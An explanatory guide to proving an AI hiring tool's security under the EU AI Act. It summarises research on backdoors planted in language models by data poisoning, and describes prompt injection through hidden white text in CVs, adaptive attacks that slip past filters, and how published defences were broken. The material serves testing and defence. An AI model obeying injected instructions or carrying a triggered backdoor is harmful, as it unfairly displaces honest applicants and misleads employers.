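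The result also held for fine-tuning, which is closer to what the hiring firm does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

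The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour in models that are small by current standards. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor. Anthropic adds in its own account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data at all, and that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

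Of several 2026 papers on these open questions, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most worrying result. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pre-training data, put the models through a clean version of the later training, and tested whether the resulting software agents would run a malicious command when triggered. With 0.1% of its data poisoned, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command for 92.7% of the test prompts. That figure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works, which fits an attacker who can try many times but overstates the risk of any single run. The success rate also rose with model size.

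This harmful behaviour needed far more poisoned documents than the gibberish did. By the paper's ratios, 0.1% of the data is roughly 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with a weaker type of trigger, the agent ran the command for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% for the same trigger at the full 0.1%. So 250 documents are probably not enough for everything an attacker might want, although 2,500 still worked occasionally. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that in fine-tuning the number of poisoned examples matters rather than their share, but found that the poisoning did not work with fewer than 750.

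*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how easily an outsider could get text into training data through public comment sections, by simulating the steps from web page to training set. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 72% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the quality filters, which gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. The filters stop most inserted comments, but the web is so large that this route could still affect more documents than all of Wikipedia contributes.

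Graf and colleagues report a more reassuring result. They poisoned models to prefer one brand over another. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model ten times larger kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. One plausible explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning constantly involves general preferences and so overwrites them, but leaves a backdoor intact because it never shows the model the trigger. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

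The percentage of data that is poisoned is still the right measure for general damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that models' error in predicting clean text rose fairly regularly as the poisoned share grew. It did not test for backdoors. Together with the other results, this means a provider who watches overall quality will notice crude contamination of a large part of the data but will very likely miss a few hundred well-aimed records.

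### What a spot check can find

Spot checks are a common form of quality control, but they can miss a small number of poisoned records. Suppose 250 of the firm's 500,000 applications are poisoned. A random sample of 2,000 contains one of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is about (1 − 250/500,000)^2,000, or 37%. In that case, even a reviewer with perfect judgement could truthfully write in the file that "we reviewed 2,000 randomly selected records and found no anomalies".

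To reduce that chance to 5%, the reviewer would have to read about 6,000 applications, and to reduce it to 1%, about 9,100. That is tedious but feasible. However, these figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every poisoned record they read. If they recognise only one in ten, which may be optimistic when the tampering consists of a plausible but false hiring decision, the chance of missing every poisoned record in a sample of 2,000 rises to about 90%.

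If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned records, a larger data set weakens the check without requiring more effort from the attacker. With 5 million applications and the same 250 poisoned records, a reviewer with perfect judgement would again miss all of them about 90% of the time.

If a reviewer checks a sample of 2,000 records and finds none poisoned, the provider can rule out contamination above about 0.15% at the usual 95% confidence level, provided that the reviewer would have recognised a poisoned record. A set of 500,000 records could still contain up to about 750 poisoned ones. The provider could state these figures in the file, which would be far more informative than "no anomalies".

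Good records of origin make the same work much more effective. Suppose all 250 poisoned applications came through one job board that supplied 5,000 applications. A reviewer who knows that this board lets anyone upload documents in bulk can start there, and a random sample of 100 applications from that batch has a more than 99% chance of including at least one that is poisoned. If a spot check finds one poisoned application, the other 249 are still in the data, but a firm that knows which batch it came from can remove the whole batch and retrain.

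### Provenance, signatures and behavioural tests

*Provenance controls* limit who can add or change data and record who did. They work before training and don't depend on detecting poisoned data, which is why Hu and colleagues argue for treating the source of pre-training data as part of a system's security. The controls' weakness is that a trusted source can pass on untrusted content, as when an honest employer delivers 20,000 CVs written by strangers.

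A supplier can sign a data set by computing a fingerprint of the file, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and signing that fingerprint with a cryptographic key. The firm can then verify that it trained on exactly what the supplier signed. The signature is easy to produce and is strong evidence against tampering in transit or in storage, but it is no evidence that the data were clean when the supplier signed them. Recital 67 allows providers to use certified outside services to verify "data set integrity", and a reader should find out whether such a certificate covers only later tampering or also whether the data were clean to begin with.

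*Behavioural tests* examine the trained model instead of the data. A tester can prove that a backdoor exists by setting it off, but will rarely do so by chance without knowing the trigger. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned agents never ran the malicious command on one set of ordinary prompts and ran it in at most 0.06% of samples on another. They also did as well as clean models on tests of ability. If the hiring firm runs 3,000 ordinary CVs through its tool without a suspicious score, it can conclude that fewer than about one ordinary CV in 1,000 would get such a score, but it learns almost nothing about CVs that contain a trigger.

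Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before it takes them, because nobody can guarantee clean data. This suits their case, in which the agent tries to download and run a strange program, but it works much less well for a hiring tool, where the harmful output is a score such as 91 out of 100 that looks like any other. The firm could score a sample of the applications with a second model, from another supplier and not fine-tuned on the same data, and send any with large score differences to a recruiter. This would catch some poisoned behaviour, but it would also flag many applications that the two models score differently for legitimate reasons.

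Provenance therefore deserves more weight for this tool than for a software agent. The most convincing file would combine a record of each batch's origin, fingerprints taken on arrival, and spot checks concentrated on the batches that outsiders could most easily influence. Behavioural tests are still worth running, mostly because they sometimes find a problem, but a clean result adds little evidence.

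### What the model's supplier must hand over

The firm holds the data discussed so far, but it has never seen the trillions of words on which the licensed language model was trained, and the supplier could not have read them all. It is unclear whether Article 10 covers that data. Paragraph 1 applies to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models with data", which describes any tool built on a language model. If that wording is taken literally, the firm would have to show that the supplier's web pages are relevant to hiring and as complete as possible, which no licensee could do. On a narrower reading, Article 10 covers only the data sets that the provider itself uses for development.

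The narrower reading is more workable, but if the firm used the model without fine-tuning it, the firm could argue under paragraph 6 that only its testing data need documentation. The file would then be much thinner, even though the firm would be just as exposed to a poisoned base model. On either reading, a careful provider would list the pre-training data as a gap under item (h) and record what it obtained from the supplier.

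The firm can influence its supplier mainly through their written agreement under Article 25(4), and the Act lets the two parties decide what that agreement contains. It might entitle the firm to a description of the data sources and filters, the results of any search for backdoors, access for its own attack tests, and notice before the supplier changes the model. Without that notice, a supplier that hosts the model could update it and leave the firm with records of a component it no longer uses. But a firm of sixty people has little bargaining power against a large AI developer, and Article 25 won't apply until December 2027, by which time the firm will probably have signed its contract.

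Article 25(2) is more specific but covers a different situation, in which an employer turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool. The chatbot's supplier must disclose "known limitations and failure modes", but this is of limited use against poisoning because a supplier that never looked for backdoors has no known backdoors to disclose.

Suppliers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Article 53, which has applied since August 2025. They must keep the technical documentation described in Annex XI and give it to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information, listed in Annex XII.

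Both annexes cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the supplier curated them. Annex XI also covers how the supplier obtained and selected the data and what it did to detect unsuitable sources, which is much closer to evidence about poisoning. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", it covers adversarial testing too. Annex XII leaves out these additional items, so the hiring firm has no right under Article 53 to the parts of the documentation it most needs. The supplier may also protect its trade secrets. An entry that fits nearly every language model, such as "publicly available web data, filtered for quality", might well satisfy Annex XII.

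Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content. The Commission's template includes the names of the most heavily scraped web domains, which helps copyright holders and gives a rough idea of exposure to data poisoning. The summary is unlikely to reveal a few hundred planted documents, particularly if they were scattered as comments across thousands of small sites.

If a supplier publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters) and certain other information under a free and open-source licence, Article 53 exempts it from both sets of documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25(4) also has an open-source exception, but it expressly excludes general-purpose AI models. The supplier of an open model therefore seems to owe a written agreement to every firm that builds a high-risk system on it, including firms it doesn't know about. In practice the only written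 agreement is likely to be the licence, and open-source licences usually disclaim all responsibility. A provider who downloads such a model will probably receive little documentation, but it can fingerprint the exact file and examine the model for as long as it likes.

The most detailed safety documents are written under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter write a *Model Report* before they release a model with systemic risk. The report, which goes to the AI Office, describes the model, the company's risk analysis, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. The company publishes a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the hiring firm may see a summary or nothing.

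Even the full report might not give the firm the evidence it needs, because the code is mainly about dangers such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. A model could resist every attempt to extract a recipe for a pathogen and still obey a line of white text in a document asking for a high score, a failure the supplier was not looking for. A provider who cites a Model Report as evidence under Article 15(5) needs to explain which of the report's tests resemble an attack on a hiring tool.

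### Why the supplier's attack results don't carry over

Even if the supplier ran relevant tests and shares the results, they apply to the model before the firm fine-tuned it and connected it to other software. Either step can change how the model responds to attack.

Hu and colleagues tested their poisoned models after every stage of training. Right after pre-training, the attack rarely worked because the models had not yet learned the dialogue format they would later use. The first round of fine-tuning taught them that format with clean data, and the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model reached 92.0%. Two further rounds of training left the rate almost unchanged, at 91.3% and then 92.7%. A supplier who tested the model only after pre-training could therefore have reported a low success rate in good faith.

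The hiring firm's own fine-tuning may not have the same effect. The big jump came when a raw model became an agent, and most firms license a model that has already been through that stage. Graf and colleagues' experiments show that clean fine-tuning can also weaken poison. Because the firm can't tell beforehand whether fine-tuning will strengthen or weaken the poison, it has to repeat the attack tests on its fine-tuned model.

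A more ordinary reason to test again is that the software around a model can stop some attacks and let in others. The supplier probably typed its attacks into the model as plain text, whereas the firm's finished tool extracts the text from a PDF and surrounds it with instructions about scoring.

Evidence about origin stays valid longer than attack results. Fine-tuning doesn't change which web pages the supplier collected or how it filtered them, so the firm can copy that information into its own file for as long as it uses the same version of the model. Attack results apply only to the configuration tested, so the firm should record them with the exact version of the model, the fine-tuning data and the surrounding software, and use the supplier's results as a list of attacks to repeat.

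## Testing against attack and recording the results

The software firm must now find out how well its finished tool resists attack. Under Article 9 it must test against metrics and thresholds that it chose beforehand, but the Act sets out no test procedure. Security researchers usually describe the attacker, choose the attacks, fix a budget and define success before testing. They then record the results and repeat the tests after changes. Each step needs a written record so that a reader who wasn't there can repeat the test or dispute its result.

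### Describing the attacker

A *threat model* is the set of assumptions testers make about an attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. An attack success rate means little without one, because almost any system can withstand a casual attempt by an unskilled attacker, but few could resist a skilled team that had a year to work and a copy of the source code.

The hiring tool has several plausible attackers. An applicant wants to reach the top 30, knows only that the employer uses some kind of AI, can upload one CV, and learns only whether she got an interview. She will spend at most an evening on it. A CV-writing service wants the same result for 5,000 customers. It can pose as an employer, buy a trial account and see the score for every version of a CV it tries. A former employee of the firm knows the exact instructions the model receives with each CV.

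In testing, the CV-writing service deserves at least as much attention as the applicant. Nearly all real attackers resemble the applicant, but the service can sell any attack it discovers to people who could never have discovered it themselves.

The assumption about what the attacker knows is often the weakest part of a threat model. In a *black-box* test the attacker sees only the system's inputs and outputs, while in a *white-box* test the attacker also knows how the system works inside. Security engineers generally prefer to assume a well-informed attacker, following the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a military cipher should stay safe even after the enemy has captured the equipment. The firm can't count on keeping its instructions secret for years. Attackers can also practise on a similar model, since attacks that work on one model often work on others.

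The firm learns most by testing both with attackers who have read the tool's instructions and with attackers who haven't, and reporting the results separately. If only those who have read the instructions succeed, the tool's security depends on keeping the instructions secret, and a reader of the file will want to know how many people have seen them. The file should also name the attackers that the firm left out and explain why. Leaving out a former employee might be defensible if the firm has rewritten the instructions since that person left.

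### Choosing attacks and fixing a budget

If the tool already holds back any CV whose visible text differs from the text in the file, a test with 500 white-text CVs would test only that check and not the language model behind it. The firm could still truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%.

In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker knows about a particular defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A tester who knows about the comparison will write an instruction that is visible on the page but unlikely to be read by a busy recruiter. The two versions of the text match, so the CV passes the check and the instruction reaches the model. The firm should also switch the check off and attack the model alone, to see how much of the tool's resistance depends on that one check.

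For each attack, the file should contain the exact input or the program that generated it, its origin, and what its designer knew about the defences. It should also list the attacks that the testers considered and rejected. A sceptical reader will probably check this list first, because the easiest way to dispute a good result is to name an attack that nobody tried.

The budget limits the number of attempts, the testers' time, and the money and computing power they may use. It should reflect what the attacker in the threat model could spend. If 5,000 customers each pay €20, the CV-writing service takes in €100,000 and could reasonably spend a large part of that on finding one wording that works. A test limited to two days of a junior tester's time would simulate that attacker poorly.

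Testers should set the budget in advance, because a team that decides as it goes can stop as soon as the results look good. The record should then give the budget, what the team used, the testers' experience and the feedback they received. Testers can improve an attack step by step if they see every score, but they are mostly guessing if they see only "invited" or "rejected".

### Deciding what counts as success

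The fairest way to test a hidden instruction is to compare the tool's results for the same CV with and without it. Suppose the firm does this for 300 CVs, with these invented results: with the instruction, 45 scores rise by five points or more, 12 CVs move into the top 30, and three receive the "outstanding" rating specified in the instruction. The attack success rate is 15%, 4% or 1%, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success. If the threshold is 2%, the tool passes only when success is defined as receiving the "outstanding" rating.

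Moving into the top 30 is the best of these definitions for this tool because it matches the harm, which is that another applicant drops out. A rise from 20 to 25 points changes nothing for anyone, and an applicant who reaches 12th place without the word "outstanding" has still got what she wanted.

A language model may score the same CV differently on different runs, which complicates the comparison. If the score of an unaltered CV varies by four points from run to run, a rise of five points after an attack is weak evidence that the attack worked. The firm can measure this variation by scoring the unaltered CVs several times. It can also insert a harmless hidden sentence of the same length as the instruction, to separate the effect of the instruction from that of any extra text.

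The file should record how the firm defined a successful attack, when it adopted that definition, and who judged the doubtful cases. If another language model did the judging, the file should also state the model's version and how often it disagreed with people on a sample that both judged.

### Attack success rate and robust accuracy

Testers usually express their results in one of two ways. The attack success rate counts attempts:

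attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that a system still handles correctly when an attacker may alter them. Let x₁ to xₙ be the test inputs, yᵢ the correct output for input xᵢ, f the system, and S(xᵢ) the set of altered versions of xᵢ that the threat model allows, including the unaltered original. Then:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)]

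The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. A single altered version that fools the system reduces an input's contribution to 0. Testers cannot try every version in S, so the figure they measure is an upper limit on the true one. A better attack can lower the measured figure but not raise it.

Suppose a panel of recruiters judges that the tool places 900 of 1,000 unaltered CVs on the correct side of the top-30 line. The testers make ten attempts on each of those 900 CVs, and for 270 of them exactly one attempt succeeds. Robust accuracy is 63% (630 of 1,000). The attack success rate is 3% if the firm counts attempts (270 of 9,000) and 30% if it counts CVs (270 of 900). Both rates are correct, so the firm has to include the underlying counts in the file.

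Article 15 gives no guidance on choosing between them. Nolte and colleagues point out that it requires accuracy without clarifying what role accuracy plays in measuring robustness and cybersecurity. Robust accuracy combines these properties in one figure, which mixes ordinary mistakes with successful attacks. A tool with a robust accuracy of 63% might be excellent on unaltered CVs but easy to fool, or mediocre on unaltered CVs but impossible to fool. The firm should therefore also report its accuracy on unaltered CVs.

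### Running, recording and repeating the tests

Testers should attack the complete tool, from the uploaded PDF to the ranked list, in the version that the firm intends to sell. Ideally they did not build the defences. They should also withhold some attacks from the developers, because a filter that the developers tuned on 200 attacks will do well on those 200.

A useful record has one row for each attempt, including failed attempts and crashes. Each row gives the digital fingerprint of the CV file, the attack, the scores with and without the attack, and the verdict. It also identifies the exact version of the model, the instructions, the filters and the text extractor, and any settings that control randomness. How to count a crash depends on the threat model, because crashing the tool does not help an applicant who wants a high score but would help somebody who wants to disrupt the employer's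 hiring.

The firm can use these rows to write an entry such as "In January 2028, three testers who knew about the text comparison made 1,200 attempts on version 2.3 over ten days. Of these, 31 moved a CV into the top 30." A reader can work out the success rate (about 2.6%), ask why the testers stopped after ten days, and repeat the attacks. A reader could do none of this with an entry such as "extensive adversarial testing revealed no critical issues".

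The attack texts need protection because anyone who reads them could use them to cheat. The firm could keep them in a restricted annex and identify them in the main file by their cryptographic hashes.

The firm has to repeat the tests when it changes the model, the instructions, the filters, the extractor or the fine-tuning data. It can rerun the stored attacks automatically after every change, which takes little effort and shows whether an old weakness has returned. But stored attacks become easier to resist over time because developers fix the weaknesses they exploit. The firm also needs testers to look for new attacks after larger changes, and at regular intervals even if nothing has changed. The firm should record what changed, which tests it repeated and why it skipped the rest.

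### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose that the testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)^300. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, a statistician sets that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

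The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of attempts, the limit is about 3 divided by the number.

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The CV-writing service could make 100 attempts in an afternoon.

In the earlier example, 20 applicants for each vacancy hid instructions in their CVs, and there were 1,000 vacancies a year. If 1% of those 20,000 attempts succeeded, the tool would let through about 200 manipulated CVs a year, even though it could have passed a test of 300 attempts without a failure.

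The firm can use the same arithmetic to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 2%, it needs 149 attempts if none succeeds and 236 if one does. Three successes in 300 attempts give a measured rate of 1%, but the upper confidence limit is about 2.6%, so the firm has not shown that it meets its 2% threshold.

All these calculations rest on assumptions that adaptive attackers break. The most important is that the attempts in the test are a random sample of the attacks the tool will face. Attackers look for attacks that the testers left out, and the 1% limit doesn't apply to kinds of attack that nobody tested.

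The attempts in the test may not be independent either. If the testers pasted ten different instructions into 30 CVs each, they made 300 attempts but tried only ten distinct attacks. If each instruction works either on nearly every CV or on none, the effective sample size is ten, and the upper limit on the chance that a new instruction of the same general kind works is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. A reader can notice this only if the file gives the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of attempts.

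The 63% figure has the same weakness and can be too high or too low. Suppose that 1% of all wordings fool the tool every time and the other 99% never do. An attacker who submits one random wording 100 times has a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% for one who submits 100 different random wordings. An attacker who sees the scores can do better than 63% by building on the wordings that raised them slightly. Once a wording works, anyone who obtains it succeeds on the first attempt.

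### How weak tests misled researchers

The best-documented case of tests that overstated models' resistance to attack comes from research on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "lorry" to a picture. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny changes to the pixels, often invisible to people, can make a classifier choose a completely different label. Many researchers proposed defences, tested them by attacking their own models, and reported high accuracy under attack.

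The standard attack uses the *gradient*, a calculation of how the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that increases the error, then repeats. Some defences stopped this attack by making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that prevents its calculation. Pictures that fooled the model still existed, but the usual method could no longer find them.

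In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences from a single leading conference, all presented as secure even against attackers who knew the model. Seven relied on useless gradients. They got around this by replacing the step that made the gradients useless with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, while keeping to the limits that each original paper had set on the attacker.

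The other two defences both used *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers. The stronger of the two classified 47% of a set of small test pictures correctly under attack, so an attacker could still fool that model on more than half of them. Surviving a fair test therefore doesn't show that a defence gives strong protection.

By 2020 many inventors were using adaptive attacks to test their own defences. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues re-tested thirteen newer defences from leading conferences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Although the inventors had generally tried adaptive attacks themselves, the re-testers circumvented all thirteen defences and often brought accuracy close to zero. No single attack would have worked against every defence, so the re-testers had to study how each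 one worked and build an attack to suit it.

Tramèr and his colleagues picked their thirteen examples partly to illustrate different kinds of defence, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often defences fail in general. The nine from 2018 are closer to a complete set, since they covered one conference's defences of a particular type. Both studies show that competent people who want their defence to work regularly miss attacks that an outsider can find. The hiring firm's developers are in the same position, but they have less expertise and a launch date to meet.

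More recent work suggests that the problem persists. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve published safeguards for language models and defeated most of them in over 90% of cases, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Javier Rando and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that language models have made rigorous testing harder. With images, researchers could agree on what an attacker may do (change each pixel by up to a set amount) and on what counts as a successful attack (a wrong label). With text, an attacker may write almost anything, and people disagree about which outputs are failures. The hiring firm avoids part of this difficulty because its tool produces a score and a rank, which let the firm define a successful attack more precisely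 than the maker of a general chatbot can.

AI agents may at least make re-testing cheaper. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini and colleagues tested whether agents could break defences for image classifiers without help. One agent broke 75% of the defences from teaching exercises, but only 13% of those in real research code. Coding agents have improved a great deal since early 2025, so an agent could probably break more now. Attackers can use the same agents, so a firm that sets its budget by what human attackers could do in 2025 will set it too low.

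### Benchmarks, red teams and proofs

A *fixed benchmark* is a set of attacks that stays the same from test to test, which makes it good for comparisons. If version 2.3 of the hiring tool resists 96% of the attacks and version 2.4 resists 81%, something has gone wrong. But the benchmark can prove only that a system resists those particular attacks. A public benchmark also becomes less useful as developers train on it, deliberately or not.

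In *expert red-teaming*, skilled people play the attacker and adapt to what they see. A red team can prove that a weakness exists with one working example, but it can't prove that there are none. When it finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill, access and budget. Ten days of testing by people who have broken similar tools is much stronger evidence than ten days by people who haven't, though nobody can reliably quantify the difference.

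*Certified robustness* replaces the search for attacks with a mathematical guarantee. It proves that no change within a defined set can alter the output, including changes that nobody has thought of. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter describe a widely used method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each one, let the classifier label all of them and take the most common label. A small change to the original picture can shift the votes only slightly, so a label that wins by a wide margin has to stay the winner. The guaranteed distance R is:

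R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, and p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that receive the winning label. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A larger σ gives a longer distance for the same p but also blurs the pictures, so the classifier makes more mistakes and p falls.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method guaranteed correct labels for 49% of the pictures against any change up to a distance of 0.5. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the picture's colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. A typical test picture has about 150,000 of these values. Within the limit, an attacker could alter every value by 0.0013, about a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, or alter a single value by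 half its range. Real attackers usually make larger changes, and a sticker on a road sign is far outside the guarantee.

Guarantees complement attacks because testing with attacks gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit. If attacks reduce a classifier's accuracy to 60% and the certificate covers 49% of the pictures, 11% of the pictures remain in doubt.

This kind of certificate hardly suits the hiring tool, because an added sentence is not a small change in any useful mathematical sense. The firm can get a narrower guarantee from the tool's design. Suppose the tool discards the text in the PDF and reads only an image of the page as it would print. Pure white text on a white page leaves that image unchanged, so it can't affect the score. The firm can show this without statistics, by describing the design and testing that the software follows it. The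 guarantee doesn't cover very pale grey text or an instruction in ordinary black type, because both change the image.

For this tool, the best evidence would probably be a design that rules out invisible text, a red team that attacks everything else, and a stored set of attacks that the firm reruns after each change. A good benchmark score alone would be the easiest evidence to obtain and the least convincing.

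### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft European standard on this subject, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is dated May 2026 and follows a similar order. Clause 5 covers the overall framework. Clauses 6 to 9 cover the system's circumstances, its vulnerabilities, the threats to it and the resulting risks. Clauses 10 to 12 cover measures, testing and documentation in turn.

Clause 10 covers the attacks listed in Article 15(5) and model flaws, and divides the measures for each into five kinds. For white text in a CV they might work as follows:

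- *Prevent*: the tool reads only what is visible on the page.
- *Detect*: it flags any CV in which the visible text and the text in the file differ.
- *Respond*: it holds that CV back and alerts the recruiter.
- *Resolve*: the firm repairs the weakness that let the text through.
- *Control*: recruiters also read a few CVs from outside the top 30, which limits the damage from attacks that nobody noticed.

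Clause 11 has parts on poisoning tests, adversarial testing, confidentiality tests and red-teaming. The part on adversarial testing covers how to identify relevant attacks, how to design and run the tests, and what to assume about the attacker's knowledge. Another part, on "life cycle triggers", presumably sets out when a provider has to test again. The clause ends with acceptance criteria. Clause 12 covers documentation of the instructions for use and of each earlier stage, from the circumstances to the measures and tests.

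The free sample of the draft ends partway through the definitions in clause 3, so only people who buy the draft or take part in the committees can read clauses 4 to 12 and the annexes. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the draft from €149.80.

The page numbers in the public table of contents allow some cautious guesses. The acceptance criteria share a page with four other headings, which leaves little room for maximum attack success rates for different kinds of system. The provider probably has to set and justify its own criteria, as under Article 9. The part on threats to generative AI, including language models, takes up about a page at most, which would be little guidance for a firm whose whole product depends on a language model.

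The published definitions are useful, but they may overlap. *Indirect prompt injection* is the draft's term for attacks like the white-text CV, and its examples include documents. The definition of an adversarial example is narrower than many people would expect, since it requires a "small perturbation" of a normal input. Data poisoning includes tampering with data that a system uses while running, so on a literal reading a manipulated CV might also count as poisoning. Two firms could therefore file the same attack under different headings, which would mislead a reader who compares their results category by category.

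The draft is also relevant to the dispute over what "model flaws" means in Article 15(5). In it, CEN and CENELEC define a model flaw as a weakness in a model's design, configuration or implementation that somebody exploits to compromise the system. This supports reading the Act as covering the exploitation of flaws, not every defect, although a definition in a draft standard doesn't bind a court.

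The draft standard, prEN 18282, has no legal effect yet. It went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and the German comment period ended on 15 July. As of early December, no result appears to be public. Publication is planned for 12 January 2027, just after the end-of-2026 target that CEN and CENELEC set in 2025 for the AI Act standards.

Outsiders have also had trouble following the work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a 27 November request to the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop these standards.

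Under Principle 4 in the draft standard's introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks, so the measures provide no "guarantees against all possible attacks". The aim is proportionate mitigation based on evidence and in line with the state of the art. A firm could therefore comply with the whole standard and still sell a tool that somebody breaks soon after release, so a successful attack wouldn't prove that the firm had broken the rules. A reader of the firm's file also shouldn't treat a declaration that it followed the standard as proof that its tool is hard to break.

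Under principle 3, a provider may use alternative measures when a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible, because defences become outdated quickly and some don't exist for every type of system. But a provider could easily use it to disguise a weak file. "Reasonably attainable" could refer to what is technically possible or to what a firm of sixty people can afford, and the published definitions don't specify which.

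A convincing justification would name the missing technique, explain what prevented the firm from using it, and report how the alternative performed against the same attacks. Suppose the supplier doesn't allow the firm to retrain the licensed model to ignore instructions in CVs, so the firm filters the CVs instead. A reader should then expect results for attacks by testers who knew about the filter, including the number of attempts, the budget and every success.

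## Writing the technical documentation

After the tests, the firm has signed reports, supplier contracts and records of its fine-tuning data on three separate servers, and it has to combine them into one file before the first sale. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists nine points the file must cover, as far as they apply to the system. The annex mentions cybersecurity once and never mentions attacks, so the firm has to work out where its evidence about attacks belongs.

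### Describing the system and its parts

Point 1 is a general description of the system, including its purpose, version, user interface and links to other software. A security tester would probably start here, because it shows how an attacker can reach the tool. If CVs arrive through an employer's recruitment software, anyone who can write to that software can feed text to the model. If the firm sells both a browser version and a plug-in, it needs attack results for both, unless it can show that they share the same code from upload to score.

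Point 2 covers design and development in eight lettered items. Item 2(a) covers how the provider used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems and tools from third parties. For the language model, the firm should name the supplier and exact version, describe the fine-tuning it carried out, and report what the supplier disclosed about training data and attack tests. Punzi and colleagues, whose checklist assumes a recruitment tool built without fine-tuning, also ask for the fixed instructions that accompany each CV and for settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. A tester needs these instructions and settings to repeat an attack.

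The firm should also list what it asked the supplier for and didn't get. Article 25(4) allows the Commission's AI Office to publish model contract terms, which might help a small firm negotiate, but Punzi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that the Office had not yet published any.

Outside components other than the language model also matter. The firm probably didn't write its own PDF text extractor, which determines whether white text reaches the model. An update to this small library could undo a defence, yet an author who thinks 2(a) is only about AI could easily leave the extractor out.

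Item 2(b) covers the system's logic, the main design choices and any trade-offs the provider made to comply with Section 2. Defences nearly always involve a trade-off. Suppose the check that compares visible text with the text in the file also holds back 150 of 10,000 honest CVs, mostly because of decorative templates. At that rate, it would hold back about six of 380 honest applicants for a vacancy. If busy recruiters never open the folder of held-back CVs, the defence shuts those applicants out, and the firm has to weigh them against the number whom successful attackers would displace. Technical documentation that reports only the attacks stopped omits the honest applicants shut out.

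Item 2(c) covers the architecture. A useful diagram shows every place where text from strangers enters the tool and every check applied to it. If the diagram shows that the CV and the firm's instructions reach the model as one block of text, a reader can see why prompt injection is possible. The data records discussed earlier belong under 2(d).

Item 2(e) requires an assessment of human oversight. Recruiters can't see white text in a CV, so stating that a recruiter reviews the results, as many providers will be tempted to do, doesn't show that the review would catch this manipulation. The firm could test this by showing recruiters 50 ranked lists, each with one manipulated CV, and recording how many they catch.

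### Does the file have to contain attack tests?

Item 2(h) consists of the words "cybersecurity measures put in place". Item 2(g) is far more demanding and covers the test procedures and data, the metrics for "accuracy, robustness and compliance with other relevant requirements" of Section 2, and the test logs and all test reports, which the responsible people must date and sign.

Because resistance to attack legally counts as cybersecurity, a provider could argue that "robustness" in 2(g) means only resistance to accidents, that attacks fall under 2(h), and that a list of measures is therefore enough. A list such as "input filtering, access control, encryption, staff training" would be accurate even if the filter stopped only one attack in ten. On this reading, the file would not describe the attacker or record the number of attempts, the successes or the remaining weaknesses.

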